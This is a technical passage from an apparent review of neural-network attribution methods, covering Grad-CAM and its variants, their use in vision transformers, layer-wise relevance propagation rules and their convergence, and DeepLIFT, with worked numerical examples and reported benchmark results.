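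Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so every position gets the same channel weights and any difference between positions must come from the activations. In early layers, the activations respond to edges and textures on the dog as much as on the cat. The information about the class is then only in how the gradient varies across positions, which averaging removes.

The position-by-position product, which Rebuffi and colleagues call linear approximation, keeps this variation. At the best single layer, it did no better than Grad-CAM in the pointing game. It scored 90.2 per cent on ResNet50 and 86.4 per cent on VGG16, where Grad-CAM scored 86.6. But the pointing game uses only a map's highest point, so it would miss most of the spreading that Draelos and Carin observed. When Rebuffi and colleagues combined maps from many layers of VGG16, the best combination raised the product's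 score to 86.9 but lowered Grad-CAM's to 80.6.

Grad-CAM maps computed at a late layer depend on the class. Rebuffi and colleagues compared the maps for the most and least probable classes on 1,000 ImageNet images. The correlation between the two maps was negative for Grad-CAM and close to 1 for guided backpropagation.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still marked the right animals, which they present as a sign of robustness. But researchers normally rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so the map for "cat" shows where the remaining evidence lies without showing how weak it is compared with the evidence for "airliner".

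### Localisation and human studies

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether Grad-CAM could locate objects in ImageNet photographs, using a VGG-16 trained only on class labels. They kept the parts of each map above 15 per cent of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. For the network's top prediction, the localization error was 56.51 per cent, compared with 61.12 for a method based on the raw gradient and 57.20 for CAM. More than half of Grad-CAM's errors were wrong class predictions, which count as failures even if the box is accurate. With five predictions, CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM (45.14 against 46.41). However, CAM requires changing and retraining the network, which raised the classification error by about three points.

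Keeping only positive values is important because negative values often mark objects of other classes. In a simpler version of the test, the error rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent without this step.

The Grad-CAM paper tested faithfulness by covering patches of each image in turn and recording how far the class score fell. The rank correlation between the explanation maps and these drops, averaged over 2,510 images, was low for both methods, at 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The comparison may also favour Grad-CAM, since covering whole patches likewise produces a coarse map.

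The human studies used a hybrid, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. In one study, 43 crowd workers saw maps of images containing two kinds of object and said which kind each map depicted. They were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the hybrid helped modestly.

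In another study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale where +2 meant VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

In Guided Grad-CAM, almost all the class-specific information comes from the coarse map. The fine detail, such as stripes and whiskers, is easy to misread because it comes from guided backpropagation, which would produce it for nearly any class. According to Draelos and Carin, Guided Grad-CAM also fails the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, as guided backpropagation does.

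Grad-CAM helped Selvaraju and colleagues find a bias in a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The classifier reached only 82 per cent accuracy at test time, and the maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

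A coarse map was enough here because the misleading evidence (the face) and the proper evidence (a white coat or a stethoscope) are in different places. It would help less if they were in the same place. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that tested attribution methods with users, found the methods sufficient for spotting biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. One explanation Fel considers is that the maps show which parts of an image influence the network's output, but not which features the network detects there.

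### Same accuracy, different maps

Grad-CAM uses internal activations, so its maps depend on how a network computes its output as well as on the output itself. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, exploited this by altering the weights and structure of a VGG-16. They could make the maps show whatever they chose while the network's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.6 per cent. One altered network gave the same map for every image, and another gave patterns that varied with the image but were unrelated to the decision. A third gave normal maps unless the photograph contained a particular sticker.

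Some of these networks have the same outputs as the original, apart from rounding errors. Grad-CAM therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with identical outputs have identical explanations. The raw gradient satisfies it, because a derivative depends only on the function the network computes. HiResCAM, like Grad-CAM, multiplies gradients by internal activations, so it can't satisfy the requirement in general either.

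Viering and colleagues stress that Grad-CAM remains useful for normally trained networks, and that anyone inspecting the altered architecture could discover the changes. They also point out that nobody knows exactly which network properties Grad-CAM relies on, so it is hard to rule out that ordinary training sometimes produces a network on which it fails.

### Expected Grad-CAM

Differentiating only the upper layers does not avoid the problem that motivated integrated gradients. Once an activation is so high that the logit no longer changes with it, its gradient is zero, so HiResCAM assigns it zero attribution and the channel's weight in Grad-CAM falls. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by averaging the gradients over many inputs before computing the channel weights. These inputs lie between the photograph and reference images drawn from the data, with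 added noise. The method thus combines the path of integrated gradients with the noise of SmoothGrad, but it still averages the gradients over positions, so Draelos and Carin's objection still applies.

On VGG-16, the new method raised the score for inserting pixels in order of importance from 0.60 to 0.65, while the deletion score stayed at 0.09. On ResNet-50, the insertion score rose only from 0.86 to 0.87. Each map took about 20 times as long to compute.

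Infidelity on VGG-16 fell from 8.12 to 4.99, although HiResCAM reached 5.73 without any altered inputs. Comparing these scores requires caution because Buono and colleagues report infidelities of 94.2 for Grad-CAM and 77.6 for HiResCAM on CIFAR-10 images, even though the two methods should give identical maps at the last stage of a ResNet-50. That gap must come from sampling or implementation, so similar gaps between other methods may mean little.

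Many more variants change the channel weights in other ways. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) finds that they improve different steps of the calculation and that none is best overall.

### Grad-CAM in vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Attention layers then pass information between the tokens. In the original design, an extra "class token" collects the information used for the final classification. To apply Grad-CAM, researchers treat the patch tokens as positions on a grid, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes. They treat the entries of each token as channels.

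The choice of layer is less obvious in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last block don't affect the logit. Their gradient is zero and the map is blank, so one has to use activations from before the last attention step. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places within each transformer block where Grad-CAM could be applied. Each gives the map a different mathematical meaning, so two papers can report "Grad-CAM" results for the same transformer after computing different things. The paper also examined 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or close relatives to vision transformers, and found that most did not fully explain how they had done so.

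The link between positions and pixels is also weaker. Attention can move information between any two patches from the first block onwards, so a token in a late block may carry information from anywhere in the image. Wall and colleagues warn that deeper layers often lose the strict localisation of convolutional feature maps.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports deletion scores, where lower is better, for a small transformer trained on semiconductor wafer maps. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as a random ranking (0.480). Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace the flow of information, scored 0.221.

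Grad-CAM scored no better on convolutional networks with the same data (0.495 to 0.525), so the difficulty may come partly from the wafer maps and not only from the transformer. The advantage of attention-based methods did not carry over to MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects. There, RISE, which uses neither gradients nor attention, did better than both attention-based methods. Attention rollout also does not depend on the class being explained, so it can't replace Grad-CAM where class sensitivity matters.

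*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks. Grad-CAM and its relative Grad-CAM++ had the best localisation scores on most of the networks when the target was a box around the object. Tests with masks that followed the object's exact outline showed that this lead came largely from saturation of the box-based score, not from accurate localisation. On transformers in which every patch can attend to every other, both methods' maps were unstable under small changes to the image. Attention rollout was stable on these transformers but located objects poorly. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that a method's rank on convolutional networks does not reliably predict its rank on transformers.

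## LRP: redistributing the output layer by layer

Grad-CAM stops at an internal layer, so it does not show which pixels produced the activations there. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) continues down to the pixels. It starts from the value of the explained logit and divides that value among the units in the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and so on until every pixel has a share. Depending on the division rule, the resulting map of pixel shares can be as noisy as the raw gradient or so smooth that it hardly changes with the class being explained.

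### Conservation and the rules for dividing

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) calls a unit's share of the output its relevance, R. It defines LRP by a conservation condition, which requires the relevances in each layer to add up to the output f(x). This extends completeness from the pixels to every layer.

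Many ways of distributing relevance satisfy the conservation condition. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 6 and −4 from its two inputs, so its net input is 2, and its relevance is also 2. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions gives (1.2, 0.8). These add up to 2, but the second input now appears to support the output even though its contribution was negative. Bach and colleagues use a similar case to show that conservation alone doesn't guarantee a meaningful map.

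Their basic rule keeps the signs. Let zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ be the contribution of input i to unit j, where aᵢ is the input's activation and wᵢⱼ the weight, and let zⱼ be the unit's net input. Then input i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

from unit j, and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds. In the example, the inputs get 6 and −4.

When the contributions nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the shares can become very large. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a fixed amount ε. With ε = 2, the denominator in the example is 4 and the inputs get (3, −2), so half the relevance is lost. A unit with a net input of 18 would lose only a tenth, so the epsilon rule mainly suppresses units that are barely active.

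The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately. In the form now usual, it is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

where zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions and zⱼ⁻ the sum of the negative ones. (Bach and colleagues wrote it with a plus sign and α + β = 1.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, also called the z⁺-rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether. Two related methods, deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, use the same rule.

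A later variant, the gamma rule, adds γ times the positive part to each contribution before dividing:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γzⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule.

| Rule | Relevance of the two inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (6, −4) | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 2 | (3, −2) | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | (4, −2) | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (3, −1) | 2 |
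| Positive-only | (2, 0) | 2 |

Treating positive and negative contributions separately can exaggerate small ones. If two inputs contribute 6 and −0.01 to a unit with relevance 5.99, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 assigns them relevances of 11.98 and −5.99. The second input hardly affected the unit, but it receives all of the negative relevance because its contribution is the only negative one.

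Offsets break conservation even under the basic rule. If the unit with contributions 6 and −4 also has an offset of −1, its net input is 1. If its relevance is also 1, the inputs still get 6 and −4, which add up to 2 instead of 1. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the difference over the inputs if necessary.

### The basic rule is gradient times input

In a ReLU network without offsets, the basic rule gives exactly the raw gradient multiplied by the image. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the logit f with respect to the activation aⱼ. Then the relevance Rⱼ equals aⱼgⱼ in every layer. This holds at the output because the relevance there is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1.

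Now suppose it holds in some layer. For an active unit aⱼ = zⱼ, so Rⱼ/zⱼ = gⱼ. An inactive unit has zero relevance and passes nothing down. Input i therefore receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ = aᵢgᵢ

where the sum runs over the active units. The last step is the chain rule. At the pixels, the result is Rᵢ = xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The proof also shows why a small denominator does little harm in such a network, because Rⱼ shrinks with zⱼ and their ratio is an ordinary derivative. The equality still holds with offsets if zⱼ includes them, but the relevances then no longer add up to the logit.

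With the basic rule, LRP does not smooth the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the image can add outlines, as it does for integrated gradients, but does not remove the noise.

### Replacing the slope of each activation

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found a formulation that covers other activation functions too. In the gradient, each path through the network contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes φ′(z) at the activation functions it crosses. Ancona and colleagues replace φ′(z) with another function g(z) and leave the rest alone. The epsilon rule with a very small ε is the input multiplied by this modified gradient, with

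g(z) = φ(z)/z

For a ReLU this ratio equals the true slope, and for the S-shaped function tanh it is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 3, tanh is almost flat, with a slope of 0.010, but the ratio is 0.33. A saturated unit can therefore still pass relevance down, whereas using the raw gradient would nearly block it.

The ratio φ(z)/z is an average slope only if φ(0) = 0. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. At z = −0.01 the ratio is about −50, which has the wrong sign. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations (softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU). The relevance was concentrated on a few pixels of each handwritten digit.

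Many transformers use the GELU activation, φ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The ratio φ(z)/z is then Φ(z), which lies between 0 and 1. SmoothGrad's averaging also gives a ReLU a slope of Φ(z) when the Gaussian noise at its input has a standard deviation of 1.

A larger ε smooths as well, and with one hidden layer the surrogate is exact. If the epsilon rule applies only in that layer, an active ReLU unit has the modified slope z/(z + ε), which rises gradually from 0 towards 1. This is the slope of

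φ_ε(z) = z − ε ln(1 + z/ε) for z > 0, and 0 otherwise

The map before multiplication by the image is therefore the gradient of the same network with φ_ε in place of the ReLU. The match is only approximate in deeper networks, because LRP takes each z from the original network rather than the surrogate.

The positive-only rule generally has no surrogate function. Take the two-unit example used for guided backpropagation,

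f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁)

For positive inputs, f equals x₂. The rule gives all of this relevance to the first unit, which divides it between the inputs in the ratio x₁ to x₂. Dividing each input's relevance by its value gives a modified gradient with both entries equal to x₂/(x₁ + x₂). The first entry rises as x₂ grows, while the second falls as x₁ grows. These two rates would be equal if the modified gradient were the gradient of a function.

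At (1, 1), the positive-only map is (0.5, 0.5), whereas the basic rule returns the correct (0, 1). The competing class ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3 ReLU(x₁) has a score of −1 there, and its positive-only map is (−0.5, −0.5), the same explanation with the opposite sign.

LRP is thus a family of methods, ranging from the basic rule, which reproduces the network's own gradient, to the positive-only rule, which smooths so strongly that the map may no longer depend on the class. Between them, a larger ε suppresses weakly active units, and a larger γ gradually removes negative evidence.

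### Why positive-only maps converge

Sixt and colleagues proved that the result in the two-unit example holds more generally. Sending relevance down through one layer multiplies it by a matrix, each column of which lists how one upper unit divides its relevance among the units below. Under the positive-only rule, no entry in the matrix is negative.

Suppose each layer has two units and redistributes relevance using a matrix with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After one layer, relevance that started at the first unit is distributed as (0.7, 0.3), and relevance that started at the second as (0.4, 0.6). The first entries differ by 0.3. Each further layer multiplies this difference by 0.3, so after five layers it is 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002. The distributions are then about (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), so the starting unit hardly affects the result.

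The theorem covers an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit. As long as the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying it by any vector v gives

Cv = (γ·v) c

so the result always points along c, and v affects only its size and sign. In LRP, v carries the information from the later layers, including which class one is explaining. The vector c depends on the image and the earlier layers. Researchers usually rescale a map before drawing it, which removes the difference in size.

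The columns of a non-negative matrix lie within a cone. Each multiplication forms weighted averages of these columns, which stay inside the cone, and the cone narrows. Negative entries can prevent this narrowing. For example, the columns (3, −2) and (−1, 2) also each sum to 1, but their first entries differ by 4, and after five such layers the difference grows to 1,024.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. The columns approached each other exponentially fast and became identical, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers can slow convergence because each unit sends relevance only to a small region. With 1 × 1 filters, convergence happens separately at each position. Larger filters overlap and mix the positions, which matters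 most in the late layers of ResNet-50, where the grid is only 7 × 7.

Convergence in trained networks can be measured by replacing the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors, sending these down by the usual rules, and computing the cosine of the angle between the resulting vectors. The cosine is 1 if two of them point in the same direction. One study did this for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, with 200 images and five random vectors per image.

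All the methods with altered backward rules reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. The common alpha-beta setting of α = 2 and β = 1 also converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16, but the maps were also noisier. Under the positive-only rule, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

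Convergence was visible in ordinary maps. Sixt and colleagues used the positive-only rule on VGG-16 to explain both "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for one image. After they rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them came to only 0.00037. Convergence also explains why randomising the later layers has little effect, although Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the maps' alignment with the input.

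Sixt and colleagues also draw on earlier experiments which found that convolutional classifiers respond more to texture than to shape. For example, they classify a cat-shaped figure with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The altered backward rules nevertheless tend to highlight contours. This suggests that the maps reflect early features more than the final decision, though the evidence is indirect, since an edge can matter in one image even if texture matters more on average.

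### Different rules for different layers

Many users of LRP apply different rules to different layers. They commonly use the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020) describes maps of tissue images computed using the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the last layer and the alpha-beta rule below it.

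The combination makes sense given the theorem, because the fully connected layers contain much of the information about the class and the basic rule passes it on without convergence. The alpha-beta rule then suppresses the noise that the convolutional layers would otherwise add.

When Sixt and colleagues tested this combination on VGG-16, randomising the weights mostly made whole regions of the maps stronger or weaker. The fine structure within each region stayed the same, because convergence began as soon as the alpha-beta rule took over. As with Guided Grad-CAM, such a map can locate an object well, since localisation depends mainly on the coarse part, but its fine detail carries little information about the class.

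ResNet-50 benefits less because it has only one fully connected layer, and the average pooling below it sends the same vector to every position of the 7 × 7 grid. The class signal therefore can't distinguish between regions at this stage, and the convolutional layers that follow in the backward pass mix the positions again.

Other researchers proposed contrastive variants, which subtract what the classes have in common. Contrastive LRP computes one map for the explained class and another for all the remaining classes, and rescales each to the same total. It then subtracts the second map from the first and keeps the positive values. In the example with two units per layer, the subtraction after five layers leaves about (0.002, −0.002). This difference looks as strong as any other map when drawn on its own scale, although it is less than 1 per cent of the relevance in either original map.

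Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation subtracts earlier, in the final fully connected layer. It combines that layer's positive-only matrix with the same matrix computed from weights of opposite sign, which introduces negative relevance at the top. The papers that introduced the mixed and contrastive rules reported better class sensitivity. Sixt and colleagues agree that it improves, but object that the layers below still converge and that a network with several fully connected layers would become insensitive to the class again.

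These replies weaken the practical objection more than the theoretical one. A mixed rule may correctly show which of two animals supports the prediction. But it can show which details of the animal distinguish one breed from another only if the fine structure of the explanation depends on the class, and in the tests on VGG-16 it hardly did.

### Averages of LRP maps

LRP can also be combined with SmoothGrad by averaging LRP maps over noisy copies of an image. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, examined how many copies such an average requires. The answer depends on how widely a single attribution can vary. If all its values lie in a range of width r, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most t with probability 1 − δ for

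m = r² ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

copies. For the raw gradient, the available bound on r involves the product of the sizes of the weights in all layers. For the positive-only rule, with a total relevance of 1, r is simply 1, whatever the weights.

Even this bound is far too loose to be useful in practice. If the relevance were shared equally among 150,528 pixel values, each would get about 0.0000066. Guaranteeing an error no larger than that with 95 per cent probability would take about 42 billion copies. With α = 2 and β = 1, the bound on r for a 16-layer network is 3 × 2³⁰, or about three billion, although it still doesn't depend on the weights.

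The three researchers suggest that this independence explains why randomising the weights changes LRP maps so little. Independence can explain why the values stay within limits, but not why their pattern stays the same. Rank-one convergence explains the pattern more directly.

Their experiments show the actual differences more clearly. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks: ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network EfficientNet-V2-S, and Swin-V2-Tiny, a vision transformer. For each image they computed two separate averages of m maps and measured the distance between them. With m = 25 noisy copies, the distance on ResNet-50 was 447 times as large for the squared gradient as for positive-only LRP. On Swin the ratio was about 14,000.

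Most of that gap comes from scale, and the same may be true of ERIG's lead in stability. The table gives the ratios after rescaling every average to the same length. Values above 1 mean the LRP average was more stable. Each cell lists the ratio for 25 noisy copies and then for 100.

| Network | Positive-only | α = 2, β = 1 | Gamma, γ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2, 3.1 | 1.0, 1.3 | 2.2, 2.9 |
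| EfficientNet-V2-S | 3.3, 4.9 | 1.3, 1.9 | 3.3, 4.9 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 3.3, 5.0 | 1.5, 2.1 | 0.4, 0.3 |

Since the error falls roughly as 1/√m, a ratio of 3 means that the squared gradient needs about nine times as many copies as the positive-only rule. But that rule's maps vary little because so much of the network has little influence on them.

On Swin, the gamma rule was two to three times less stable than the squared gradient, possibly because its denominator can come close to zero. With contributions of 2 and −4 and γ = 1, the denominator is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. In a ReLU network, a hidden unit with those contributions would output zero and have no relevance to redistribute, but a transformer contains many units that pass on negative values. Binder and colleagues found signs of outliers at γ = 100 and concluded that this value is often too small. Their guarantee for the gamma rule requires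 γ to be large enough for the positive contributions to dominate, but they did not check this condition in the experiments.

### Products in attention layers

Transformers contain operations that the rules so far don't cover. In an attention layer, the output for token j is

Oⱼ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢ

where Vᵢ is the information token i offers, called its value, and Aⱼᵢ is the weight that token j gives it. The weights come from a softmax applied to scores Zⱼᵢ, which are themselves products of two vectors, a "query" from token j and a "key" from token i. Both A and V depend on the input, so LRP has to decide how to divide relevance between two factors.

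Early adaptations avoided part of the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, and stopped the backward pass at the layer of interest. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some later implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the fully connected blocks between them.

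If an attention weight A = 0.5 multiplies a value V = 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, gradient times input gives each factor 0.5 × 4 = 2. The total is 4, so every such product doubles the relevance. CP-LRP (2022) and AttnLRP (2024) both restore conservation. CP-LRP treats A as a constant and gives all the relevance to V, while AttnLRP gives each factor half.

CP-LRP has a clear surrogate, namely a transformer whose attention weights stay fixed at their values for the current input. The map can show what information the tokens supplied, but not why the network attended to those tokens. AttnLRP aims to include that as well. It passes half the relevance back through the softmax, using a first-order approximation:

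R(Zⱼᵢ) = Zⱼᵢ [R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ Σₖ R(Aⱼₖ)]

Adding the same number to all of a token's scores doesn't change the softmax or the network's output, but it can change the relevances this rule gives the scores. Suppose two scores are equal, so both weights are 0.5, and the weights have relevances 1 and 0. The rule gives the scores relevances (0, 0) if both scores are 0, and (5, −5) if both are 10.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem with products of three factors. Let f = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. Equal division gives (6, 6, 12) if the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, but (12, 6, 6) if it first multiplies x₂ by x₃. AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, as Grad-CAM does. The same choice arises in linear attention, a variant without the softmax, where a program can multiply the three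 matrices in either order.

Their benchmark is leave-one-out, the drop in the output from removing a single input. In the example, setting any input to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so each input scores 24. These scores add up to 72, so a method that conserves relevance cannot match them exactly and can at best give each of the three inputs 8.

The comparison between CP-LRP and AttnLRP used BERT, a language model, on two sets of film reviews labelled by sentiment. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule for products could be better in the early ones. But AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete many inputs in order of importance, so which method seems more faithful depends on whether the test removes inputs one at a time or in groups.

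You et al. attribute part of AttnLRP's error to the softmax rule. When all the scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal and the local slope carries little information, even though removing one token could change the output substantially.

### Normalisation layers and recent extensions

Relevance can vanish in normalisation layers, which is the opposite of the problem with products. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the entries by the same positive number therefore leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. For any function unchanged by such scaling, gradient times input sums to zero over the inputs.

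With two entries, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised first entry is 1. It stays at 1 as long as x₁ is larger than x₂, so its gradient is (0, 0). Treating the standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass makes the layer linear, and the basic rule then gives (1.5, −0.5), which adds up to 1. The surrogate is a network with a fixed normalisation scale. Batch normalisation is simpler, because a trained network already uses a fixed mean and scale, and one can merge them into a neighbouring linear layer.

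*Revisiting LRP* (2025) extends these rules, arguing that explanations of transformers also need to attribute relevance to position. A transformer receives information about each token's position as well as its content, and a relevance map that counts only content can miss the positional information.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to remove the need to write new rules for every architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, works on the graph of elementary operations that standard software records to compute gradients. It runs the network, adds the information LRP needs to each operation, and then sends relevance backwards. It normally processes an operation only after relevance has arrived from everything that used the operation's output. Using the recorded graph makes LRP easier to apply to new models, but a rule that follows the recorded operations can depend on how a programmer grouped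 them, as the product of three factors shows.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses LRP to find which variables influence a transformer's forecasts. Like Ancona and colleagues, it writes LRP as the input times a modified gradient. The modifications are local changes at the activation, attention and normalisation layers, so computing a relevance map takes one backward pass. The paper then averages each variable's absolute relevance over the data and uses the result as a stand-in for the variable's average squared gradient.

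The two measures can rank variables differently because relevance includes the size of the input. For the forecast x₁ + 2x₂, with typical absolute values of 10 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the average relevances are 10 and 2, while the squared gradients are 1 and 4. Rescaling the variables to a common size first removes this particular discrepancy.

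## DeepLIFT: replacing slopes with differences from a reference

DeepLIFT divides up the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a reference input, whereas LRP divides up the output itself. It does this with something close to ordinary backpropagation. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) wanted a method that registers saturated features, as integrated gradients does, but takes only one backward pass.

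### Multipliers and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT first runs both the image and the reference through the network. For any unit, Δ stands for its value on the image minus its value on the reference. If the method credits a unit x with an amount C of the output's change Δt, the unit's multiplier is

m = C / Δx

A multiplier is like a derivative, but for a finite change. Multipliers also obey a chain rule,

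m(xᵢ → t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) · m(yⱼ → t)

where the yⱼ are the units of a layer in between. One backward pass therefore gives every pixel's multiplier, and multiplying it by the pixel's own Δ gives the attribution. The attributions add up to Δt, so completeness holds.

In a linear layer the multipliers are simply the weights. The offsets cancel, because they are the same in both runs. An activation function φ has only one input z, so completeness leaves no choice about its multiplier. If z₀ is the value of z on the reference,

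m = (φ(z) − φ(z₀)) / (z − z₀)

This is the Rescale rule. Ancona and colleagues proved that it amounts to replacing each activation's slope with its average slope between z₀ and z. For a ReLU, the average is 1 if the unit is active in both runs, 0 if it is active in neither, and between 0 and 1 if it is active in only one. For example, it is 3/4 when z₀ = −1 and z = 3.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the Rescale rule with ReLU(x − 10) and a reference of 0. As x goes from 9.99 to 10.01, gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01. The Rescale attribution rises from 0 to 0.01. Unlike SmoothGrad, the rule removes the jump without evaluating any neighbouring input.

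### How much the rule smooths

With one hidden layer, Rescale gives exactly the same map as integrated gradients. As the input moves in a straight line from the reference to the image, each hidden unit's z also moves in a straight line from z₀ to z, so its average slope along the path is the ratio above. The surrogate is then the same network with a smoother activation. For a unit that is inactive on the reference, this activation is

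z − |z₀| ln(1 + z/|z₀|) for z > 0, and 0 otherwise

which is the function behind LRP's epsilon rule, with |z₀| in place of ε. The reference therefore sets a separate amount of smoothing for each unit.

A unit with z₀ = 0 gets no smoothing, because its average slope is 1 for every positive z and 0 for every negative z. In a ReLU network without offsets, an all-zero reference makes every z₀ zero, so DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule reduces to gradient times input.

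### Two ways to write one function

In deeper networks the equivalence with integrated gradients breaks down, and the map starts to depend on how the network is wired. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

These are the same function. If x₁ is greater than 1, both equal ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), and otherwise both are 0. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and at the reference (0, 0) it is 0.

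In f, the outer unit's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 0.5. The inner slopes are both 1, so the attributions are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. In g, the input to the inner unit that receives x₁ − 1 goes from −1 to 2, and the unit's average slope is 2/3. The outer unit's input goes from 0 to 1 and its slope is 1, so the attributions are 2 and −1.

Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Along the path (3α, α) the output is ReLU(2α − 1) however one writes the function, so the gradient is zero for the first half of the path and (1, −1) for the second. Rescale goes wrong on g because it uses only the endpoints, where the outer unit's input is 0 and 1. Between them, that input first falls to −1/3 and becomes positive only after the halfway point.

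Sundararajan and colleagues blame the chain rule, which they say fails for finite differences. The rule does hold when a single unit y lies between x and t, since (Δt/Δy)(Δy/Δx) = Δt/Δx. It can fail when several units feed into one, because their start and end values don't determine how they changed relative to each other in between.

The wiring also affects whether the Rescale map has a sharp jump. With x₁ fixed at 3, the output reaches zero when x₂ rises to 2. At that point the map for f fades smoothly to (0, 0), but the map for g jumps from about (2, −2) to (0, 0) because its outer unit has z₀ = 0. The multipliers for g are not the gradient of any surrogate function either, because they predict a change of −0.41 along a path from (2, 1) to (3, 2) just below the line x₂ = x₁ − 1, but no change along the return path just above it.

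### Whether dependence on wiring is a fault

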